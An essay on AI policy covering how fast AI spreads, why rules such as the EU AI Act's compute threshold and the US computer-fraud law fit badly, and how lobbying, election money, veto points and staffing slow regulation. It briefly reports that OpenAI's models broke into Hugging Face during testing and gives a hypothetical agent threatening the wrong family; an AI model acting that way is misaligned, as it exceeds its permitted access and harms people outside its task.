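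They used to think AI adoption feels so fast because of a cognitive bias, but now think the feeling has a real cause. People who bought a computer and a dial-up connection in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall, and had practised at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. Even people who decide against it face that decision sooner than they used to.

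AI companies have adopted the technology fastest. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure how much of the work Claude did, as the study of software releases shows. Still, such a large change in little more than a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that adoption must take decades. But Anthropic had unusual advantages. Its staff understand the technology, it makes the product it uses, and it needs no licence from a regulator to let a model write internal code.

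### Whether slow diffusion gives institutions time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a better model from an effect on society. Governments and organisations can intervene at each step, so they need to worry less about how quickly models improve. Narayanan told Mounk that ordinary measures, such as helping people learn new skills, would be too slow if the transformation took only a year or two. He thinks they can work if it takes decades.

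He also admitted that ordinary policymaking is often very slow. Social media had massive effects on society for well over a decade, he said, before research caught up and policymakers took notice. Slow diffusion helps institutions only if they use the extra time. American states took about half a century to replace the old rules on workplace accidents, while machine industry continued to develop.

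Critics also object that some harms need only a few users. A criminal group can try a new model on the day of its release without training a large staff or consulting a regulator. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

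They draw some reassurance from older software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, yet they have been used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. For a biological attack, an attacker also needs more than AI, including materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can tighten controls on these, for instance through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

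Slow diffusion can increase the harm from cyberattacks, though. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies tend to adopt new tools slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor list them among the systems that lack adequate defences. If attackers start using a model at once and a hospital needs two years to find the money and staff for better defences, the hospital is exposed for most of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting access to the most capable models would help only briefly, because models that anyone can download are at most months behind.

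The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment, because OpenAI's models carried it out during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test in which models can reach outside systems is a form of deployment. But on that definition, a dangerous deployment can happen inside one company before wider diffusion has begun.

AI research is the other important exception, because it can speed up when only a handful of companies adopt AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this speed-up may have started. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument by Citadel Securities that a technology's ability to improve itself doesn't make it spread through the economy faster.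 The argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass automation. It is less helpful to a regulator, who would face faster changes in the models whether or not ordinary firms were using them.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the writer Scott Alexander, who considers self-improving AI central to the dispute. They say that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system, and that researchers are nowhere close to building self-improving AI. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if researchers do build such AI.

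Slow adoption will also slow AI itself if models must learn from real offices and hospitals. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this need for real-world learning as a key assumption behind slow forecasts. Slow adoption won't have this effect if models can learn from exercises that a computer marks automatically, and the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics fits that possibility. Research may be harder to learn this way. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) bases its conclusion on two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

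The figures on profits and software releases can test part of the dispute. The case for slow economic change will be much stronger if, several years from now, profits and releases still lag far behind AI's abilities and companies built around AI do no better than their older competitors. It will be weaker if releases begin to rise as fast as the amount of code written. Neither result would be much evidence about attacks or AI research, where average adoption hardly matters. For attacks, the best evidence would be the damage to poorly defended organisations in the months after a powerful model becomes freely available. For research, outsiders would need to measure how much faster a company improves its models when it has better AI but the same staff and computing power, and the companies hold most of that data.

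Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could have large effects in particular fields. They consider such abilities necessary for those effects but not always sufficient. Such a warning could help a hospital decide when to strengthen its defences, but the hospital would still need the money and staff to do so.

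## Why rules for a new technology often fit it badly

An early warning about AI helps lawmakers only if they can turn it into a rule that fits the problem. Even well-meaning lawmakers often fail at this. The technology may change while they are drafting, the quantity they chose to measure may stop being a good guide to the danger, or people may use broad wording against conduct nobody had in mind.

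### A draft overtaken by its subject

The European Commission spent about two years preparing the AI Act before publishing its proposal in April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the first public sign of the Act to a few cryptic sentences in a Commission paper for a leaders' meeting in 2019. The Commission started from product-safety law, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), and the Parliament later pressed for more protection of fundamental rights.

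Product-safety law suits things with a known purpose. The draft sorted AI applications into four risk classes by intended use, as *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) explains. It imposed no duties on a spam filter, which posed minimal risk, and banned a few uses that posed an unacceptable risk.

This approach fails when a developer doesn't know what its product will be used for. A language model that drafts emails can also screen job applicants or answer medical questions. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021, the year of the proposal, for models trained on massive amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. The draft had no obvious category for them. A small company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have had to meet the high-risk duties, even though only the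 model's developer knew how the model had been trained.

The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments), tried to fix the problem with different definitions. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes these definitions, and *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) gives the dates of the two bodies' positions.

| Version | What decides how the law treats an AI product |
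|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | The use for which its provider intends it |
| Council, December 2022 | For general-purpose systems, whether the provider intends them to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation |
| Parliament, June 2023 | For general-purpose systems, whether people can adapt them to uses for which nobody specifically designed them |
| Final Act, 2024 | For general-purpose models, whether they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks |

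Over three years, EU lawmakers went from defining general-purpose AI by the provider's intentions to defining it by the model's capabilities. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) says general-purpose AI was added to the Act because the language models of late 2022 came as a surprise. This explanation fits the Parliament's version better than the Council's. France had proposed the Council's definition earlier in 2022, and the Council adopted it within a week of ChatGPT's release. Some officials had therefore noticed general-purpose AI before the public did, but their definition still relied on the provider's intentions.

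The final Act keeps the original risk classes and adds a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* uses a four-box grid to explain the result, because the Act distinguishes models from the systems built on them, and general purposes from specific ones. If lawmakers had started in 2023, they would probably have written simpler rules.

Better information in 2021 might have helped a little. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the year before, so a well-informed drafter could have seen that some models had no single purpose. But nobody could have been sure how much this would matter, which is the early half of the Collingridge dilemma. The long procedure also did some good, because if the EU had finished the Act in a year, it would probably have adopted a law with no rules for general-purpose models.

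### A number that stops tracking the danger

After adding general-purpose models to the Act, lawmakers wanted stricter duties for the most powerful ones. They had no direct measure of how dangerous a model is, so they used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A model with these capabilities counts as posing a systemic risk.

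Training compute has grown about four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). At that rate it grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so a threshold that only the largest models exceed soon covers many more. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two were above 10²⁶, the threshold the Biden administration set in one of its last acts.

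Kumar and Manning forecast later numbers by projecting the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028. They divided this share among large and small models according to the 2017–2023 pattern. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10²⁶. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

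These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Kumar and Manning calculated that rate by combining two quite different estimates, using weights they call subjective. Their data cover only notable models, so the counts are probably too low. But some of the models will never be offered in Europe, so the EU will not have to supervise all of them.

Whether 165 models is too many depends on what the threshold is for. If a certain level of ability is dangerous no matter how many other models have it, a model that was dangerous in 2023 may still be dangerous in 2028, and a long list means that there are many dangerous models. If the aim is to watch the few models whose abilities are new and poorly understood, most of the 165 don't belong on the list. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would suit that aim. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models to come within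 a factor of ten of the largest run each year through 2028. But under such a rule, a developer could escape the duties because a rival had done a larger training run.

The threshold also misses some capable models. A model can do better by using more computation when answering, as "thinking" models do, and this doesn't count as training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. But many of the techniques stop helping at some point. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times as much computation, for example, might not be able to make good use of most of it.

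*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that distillation, a way of compressing a large model's abilities into a smaller one, separates what a model can do from the size of the original training run. It recommends that any measure of performance include the computation a model uses when it runs. That would be hard to put into law, since customers choose the amount of computation after the model is on sale and can change it every day.

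Changing the threshold to correct one of these errors makes the other worse. Raising it would remove weaker models from the list but also exempt more models that extra computation could make powerful. Lowering it would do the reverse.

Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider above it can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A crude threshold may therefore be good enough as a first filter if somebody checks the doubtful cases. But checking them takes skilled staff, and the Commission's AI safety unit is small.

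The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission knew about the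 problem and had the legal power to act, so a lack of information is a poor explanation for the delay.

### Broad wording and unplanned targets

Lawmakers who use broad terms instead of numbers run a different risk. The main cautionary example in *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), by the American law professor Gregory Dickinson, is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish hackers, when few people used a computer at work and the fear was of attacks on government and financial networks. The Act made it a crime to access certain computers without authorisation, or to "exceed authorized access" and obtain information that way.

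In 1996 Congress extended the law to any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which came to mean practically any computer connected to the internet. Private parties could also sue under it. Meanwhile, computers became common at work, and employers wrote policies about how staff could use them. On one plausible reading of the law, an employee who looked at social media against company policy had exceeded her authorised access and committed a federal crime.

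Companies began to use the law against disloyal employees and in other business disputes. Prosecutors could present almost any unwelcome conduct involving a computer as a violation. They cannot charge everyone who breaks a workplace computer policy, so they have to choose whom to charge, and that choice may depend on politics or personal dislike. Dickinson's evidence is stronger on how broad the law was than on how often prosecutors abused it, because he relies on other scholars' warnings about selective enforcement and gives no count of cases.

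The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had used his valid login to search a licence-plate database for private reasons, against his department's policy. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken this law, because it covers obtaining information a person has no right to access, not misusing information they are allowed to look up. The majority pointed out that the government's reading would make it a crime to embellish an online-dating profile.

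By then the law was 35 years old. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had criticised the broad reading and proposed a narrower one as early as 2003, and lower courts had disagreed about the question for decades. Congress could have settled it with an amendment of a few words. It could hardly have foreseen the offices of 2005 when it passed the law in 1986, but by 2005 its members could see them firsthand.

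### The case for fewer technology-specific rules

Dickinson concludes from cases like this that lawmakers should rarely write laws for particular technologies. He prefers that courts apply general law, such as the rules on negligence, fraud, contract and property, to actual disputes. He argues against the common assumption that no existing law applies to a new technology.

Defamation law shows how existing law can apply to a chatbot. ChatGPT once falsely stated that an Australian mayor had been in prison for bribery. American defamation law applies when somebody is at fault for publishing a false and damaging statement, and it has never required that a person compose the words. American courts have applied it to a telephone directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A court could hold an AI company liable if a defective design caused the false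 statement, or if the company learned of it and kept publishing it. Dickinson similarly argues that the law on fraud and unfair trade already forbids websites from tricking customers with fake countdown timers.

Dickinson, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, also argues that legislators cannot know enough to write detailed rules well. To regulate self-driving cars, they would have to understand sensors and software, as well as how much risk people in different places would accept in exchange for convenience. Much of this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who may not know what they would accept until they have to choose. He notes that scientists have studied moderate drinking for a century and still disagree about whether it is good or bad for health.

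If he is right, better reporting on AI cannot solve the problem, because some of the necessary facts don't exist yet. But judges lack those facts too, and a judge deciding whether a car's design was reasonable also has to weigh safety against convenience. Judges do have the advantage of hearing evidence from both sides about one real accident, and a mistaken judgment usually affects fewer people at first than a mistaken statute.

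Dickinson also points to the influence of large companies. California rushed its 2018 privacy law through to head off a ballot initiative, and legislators relied partly on language from lobbyists. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson accepts that the law still gave users meaningful new rights.

His history of lifts also supports both sides. Some early American laws were petty or self-interested. Minnesota required licensed lift operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and the operators' union surely welcomed the rule. But other laws of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, which look like sensible precautions.

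*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that lawsuits reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have anticipated. Neither work rules out new statutes. Dickinson and Frazier would accept narrow, temporary laws where there is a real gap in existing law.

The computer-fraud law does not support their argument well, however, because its main defect was vague wording that judges had to interpret as circumstances changed, and the common law depends on the same process. General terms such as "reasonable care" have worked better, partly because judges have applied them to ordinary life for centuries, while "authorized access" had no such history when Congress adopted it.

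### What general law leaves open

Dickinson wants legal remedies to come only after harm has occurred. That is reasonable when money or a correction can repair most of the damage, as with the false story about the mayor. But a court cannot bring back someone killed by a faulty medical device or recall an engineered virus. The prospect of a lawsuit should make companies careful in advance, but only up to the amount they can pay. For example, a start-up worth $10 million has little more to fear from causing $10 billion of damage than from causing $10 million.

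A victim may also be unable to show who was at fault, as Dickinson acknowledges. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle, the cause could be the code, the training data or an unforeseeable interaction between several parts. He describes several ways in which courts could respond:

- They could leave the loss with the victim, who would rely on insurance.
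- They could presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through negligence, so that the company has to prove that it took care.
- They could impose strict liability, which makes a company pay without any proof of fault.
- They could adopt a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis and treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all people and AI systems doing the same task.

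AI agents also make it unclear whom to sue. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to collect overdue rent, and the agent sends threats to the wrong family. The landlord never asked for threats, the start-up that sells the agent didn't write them, and the company that trained the underlying model has never heard of the landlord. Under strict liability, the family wouldn't have to prove fault, but a court would still have to decide which of the three should pay, and perhaps nobody will be held responsible until a higher court rules. The court's decision could shape a whole industry, so leaving it to judges is also a way of making technology policy.

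Criminal law has a related gap. The computer-fraud law punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it isn't obvious that any human intended the break-in.

Dickinson and Frazier answer the objection that AI is different by saying that the common law has long dealt with complex systems such as industrial machinery, medicines and aircraft. The history of machinery supports them poorly, because in Ogburn's example of factory accidents, state legislatures eventually had to replace negligence law. Medicines and aircraft also have specialised regulators, which generally have to approve a new product before anyone may sell or fly it. Dickinson and Frazier add that slow courts can be better than a hasty law that locks in a mistake, but that depends on what happens to people while they wait.

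General law therefore looks adequate for many everyday harms that AI can cause, such as fraud and false statements. It is much less useful for disasters and for harms that nobody can trace to a person or company.

### Whether technology policy is worse than other policy

People who say that technology policy often makes little sense are implicitly comparing it with other policy, but there seems to be no systematic comparison of the two. In an informal comparison on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says governments do best where ordinary people and experts have long experience and the benefits are visible every day, as with water, sewers, electricity, telephones, the internet, roads and mail. He thinks they do worse than if they stayed out in nuclear energy, genetic engineering, zoning, education and medicine.

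These lists are opinion, and many readers would move items from one to the other. Still, both mix technologies with other subjects. The good list includes electricity and the internet, and the bad list includes zoning and education, which have little to do with new technology. If Hanson is right, policy for new technologies is often poor because they are new, and it should improve as people gain experience with them. Reports about AI would only partly substitute for that experience.

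Hanson also doubts that officials take in detailed advice. When the White House asked for views on AI policy, he recommended doing nothing, even though he thinks some of his own proposals, such as insurance against job losses from robots, would be better than nothing. He expected officials to reduce any answer to whether there was a problem, and feared that a "yes" would lead to bad rules.

Older fields also have rules that fit badly. Dickinson and Frazier mention a Californian flammability rule for furniture that in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants. Their other example is the American requirement to study the environmental effects of major federal projects. An average study may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and government auditors found little information on whether the studies are worth it. Writers on technology law also tend to choose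 striking failures and rarely write about rules that work. The evidence supports the claim that technology policy often fits badly, but not that it does so more often than other policy.

Speed limits regulate a technology well. Speed, like training compute, is a measurable but imperfect stand-in for danger, since a good driver on an empty road may be safe above the limit. From 1995 to 1998, Montana tried having no numerical limit and asked drivers only to be reasonable. Dickinson says most drivers prefer a posted limit, and accepts that definite rules let people plan with more certainty. A speed limit stays useful because the damage a car does in a crash at a given speed hardly changes, whereas the abilities of a model trained with a given amount of compute can change within a year.

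The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law of 1974, has also aged well. It requires a lender who refuses someone credit to give reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, concluded that lenders could not use an AI model if it was too opaque for them to give specific reasons for a refusal. The agency needed no new statute to apply this duty to AI because Congress had written it to cover refusals, however lenders reach them. The duty is also much more precise than "reasonable care", and an applicant can easily tell whether a lender has met it.

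Lawmakers could write more rules like this, which specify what people are owed without mentioning the technology. But they would first have to identify the event that triggers the duty. Refused loans were familiar long before computers made the decisions, whereas some of the harms people fear from AI have never happened.

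## What slows governments that already have the facts

Governments can know that a rule fits badly and still leave it in place for years, as Congress did with the computer-fraud law and the European Commission has done with its threshold for training compute. Such delays come from competition for attention, organised opposition, the number of people who can block a decision, rivalry between countries and a shortage of staff. Better information about AI would reduce some of these obstacles but have little effect on others.

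### Competition for attention

A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how subjects get their turn, drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three mostly independent processes. People come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anybody wants them. The politics change through elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes likely when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. A crisis or an election can open a window, but it usually closes soon, for example because attention moves elsewhere or a half-measure makes the problem look solved.

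Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 gave Congress a problem to address, and Trahan and Obernolte quickly drafted a bill on testing AI models, but the politics were unfavourable. According to The Indian Express, some members wanted to leave such a technical subject until after the November midterm elections, and others were reluctant to restrain an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of regulation. Members could hold either view while fully believing the warning.

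Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterms, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. There may therefore be an opportunity to act when the new Congress meets in January 2027, nine months after the warning. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will have grown almost fivefold during those nine months.

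How high voters rank AI depends on how pollsters ask. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published by the polling company Gallup five days before the election, found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Yet in an exit poll cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Both results can be true, because a voter can have several major factors and still care most about prices.

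The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons such as electricity bills. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building one near them, and that 48% of all Americans are strongly opposed. A politician cannot tell from these figures whether voters would reward her for a law on testing AI models.

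Such laws have broad support when pollsters ask about them. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, as Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and made them choose between the two, as they report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Proposals that favoured safety did better by 12 percentage points, about four times the difference made by either of the other features. In China the preference fell just short of statistical significance.

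Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that regulation often differs from what citizens want, especially in the United States. But their experiment measures which rules people prefer, and people can sincerely prefer a rule without basing their vote on it.

More information can draw attention to an issue, particularly when it shows visible harm. Respondents who considered AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, so news of new dangers would probably raise support for safety further. But however good the evidence became, Congress would still have had to deal with a war and the cost of healthcare.

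### Concentrated losses and scattered gains

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend their members' shared interests. Suppose a rule on AI would cost one firm $100 million and benefit ten million people by $20 each. The public would gain $200 million, twice what the firm would lose. But the firm has good reason to fight the rule. If spending $10 million on lobbying lowers the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, the firm saves $20 million on average.

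One of the ten million people faces a different calculation. Say she gives $10 to a campaign for the rule, and her gift raises its chance of passing by one in 100,000. Her expected return is a fiftieth of a cent. She will also get her $20 if the rule passes without her help, so she can leave the campaigning to others. If everyone reasons this way, nobody campaigns for the rule, even though it is worth $200 million to them in total.

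Telling her more about the rule would change little, because she could know exactly how much she stood to gain and still sensibly decide it wasn't worth an evening of her time. Information could help indirectly, because a journalist or legislator who knew the total gain might take up the cause. Large groups also organise more often than Olson's theory suggests, since some people campaign out of conviction.

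European officials hear more about AI from companies than from anyone else. *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held so far that year. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society organisations and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten. Members of the European Parliament registered another 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds with industry.

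These counts measure access, but influence is harder to establish. In early 2023, leading members of the Parliament wanted to class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. After heavy lobbying, the Parliament chose lighter duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to the lobbying, but some members had their own objections to the high-risk classification. The companies also lost some arguments. Microsoft wanted the law to regulate applications, not the underlying technology, but the final Act regulates both.

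Lobbyists also supply information. Meta sent national governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles and a justification for each change. An overworked official may find such a document useful, and few civil society groups could afford to produce a rival one. If officials get most of their facts this way, more information from the same companies will not make policy more balanced, though facts from independent experts could.

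The imbalance in resources has probably grown. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. These figures cover all digital subjects, not just AI.

### Election money in 2026

American companies and their investors can also spend on elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By CNBC's count of official filings up to 20 October 2026, groups linked to AI had spent about $78.5 million on candidates for federal office, 74% of it in primaries (reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*).

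Leading the Future, a network whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accounted for about $34 million. It wants a single national approach to AI regulation. Groups that want stronger safeguards spent about $39 million. (CNBC's breakdown leaves some $5 million unexplained.)

Olson's theory suggests that the industry's side would have much more money. The sums were similar largely because another AI company paid for much of the opposition. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found that half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which supports more oversight, came from Anthropic. In effect, the ten million people in the example had found a firm to pay for their campaign. But a firm can stop paying, and it will back the rules it favours, which may differ from those the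 public would choose.

The money didn't reliably win elections. One committee in the Leading the Future network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety rules. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost the primary 39% to 35%. In November, most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in competitive races also lost, according to a WIRED report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

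Losing may not matter much if the purpose is to frighten other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out". Election results don't show whether legislators quietly dropped bills to avoid being the next target, so this effect is hard to confirm or rule out.

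*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a strategy of advertising on subjects that appeal to voters, such as immigration and the economy, even if the advertisements never mention AI. Even voters who knew everything about AI might not recognise these advertisements as part of a campaign about it. Knowing who paid for them would help these voters more than knowing about the technology. But that information is incomplete, because the super PAC's network has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors, as HR NEWS (2026) explains in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

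### Too many people who can say no

A veto point is a stage at which somebody can stop a decision. An American federal law has to get through committees and votes in two chambers and then usually needs the president's signature. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more people have to agree and as their views grow further apart.

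The dispute over state AI laws involves several of these veto points. AI companies mostly want federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The table combines events from three 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles: *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

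| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A budget bill includes a ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removes the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state laws and withholds some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones | Colorado rewrites its AI law before any court rules on the challenge to it |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" | The proposal has no legal force |
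| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | 203 state lawmakers sign a letter opposing the freeze |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws | Opponents reply that the agency has no such power |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would limit state rules on AI developers in three areas | In November Trahan begins rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

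After some 17 months of this, the United States had neither national rules for AI developers nor a law blocking state rules. The states filled part of the gap, enacting 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Because state laws differ, each new one also makes a national law harder to agree on, as an analyst points out in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

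Some vetoes are informal. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. But the White House, which has no vote in Utah's legislature, wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lau and colleagues mention reports that incoming committee leaders in Washington were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over some of their responsibilities.

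*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 debate between Fiefia, the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate. All three agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it, a dispute that better information may not settle. The head of CCIA warned that small businesses could not afford to comply with conflicting state rules. Fiefia replied that states can try different approaches for Congress to learn from, and objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold during the freeze.

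Independent research could narrow part of this disagreement. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. A neutral estimate would help Congress judge the claim, though Congress would still have to decide how much independence a state should have, which is a question about power and values.

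### Waiting for other countries

In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, met senior officials to discuss priorities for the coming year. According to The Indian Express, they came away asking whether stricter rules would cost Europe too much if other countries did not adopt them. Many governments are waiting to see what the United States and China do. Trump, in turn, says regulation would give ground to China.

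Waiting can be sensible for a small country. If American rules made every major model safer, the country would benefit without writing any rules itself, and if it did write its own, companies might just launch their products elsewhere. But the United States and China, which other governments are watching, are also watching each other. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington that month without agreeing on safety protocols.

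Whether information could end this kind of waiting depends on what the rivals want. If each would most like both to adopt safety rules, and delays only because it fears the other will cheat, reliable inspections would solve the problem by letting each see the other keep its promise. Inspections alone would change nothing if each would most like to race ahead while the other follows the rules. An agreement would then also need penalties for breaking it. In both cases, the useful information is about the other country's conduct, and the two governments could remain stuck even with perfect knowledge of AI's dangers.

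Public opinion might not push the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, toward international regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

### Too few people to do the work

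A government also needs people who can carry out its decisions. Public figures for the main AI bodies come from different years and count different things, so any comparison is rough. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, although only about 40 people now work in its AI safety unit. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its funding was about £66 million a year, similar to what AI-linked groups spent on candidates in the 2026 American elections. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have given the centre $300 million over three years, ten times as much per year.

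Legal powers matter as much as money. The AI Office can demand information from companies and order changes to a model. The British institute has more resources for testing, but it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

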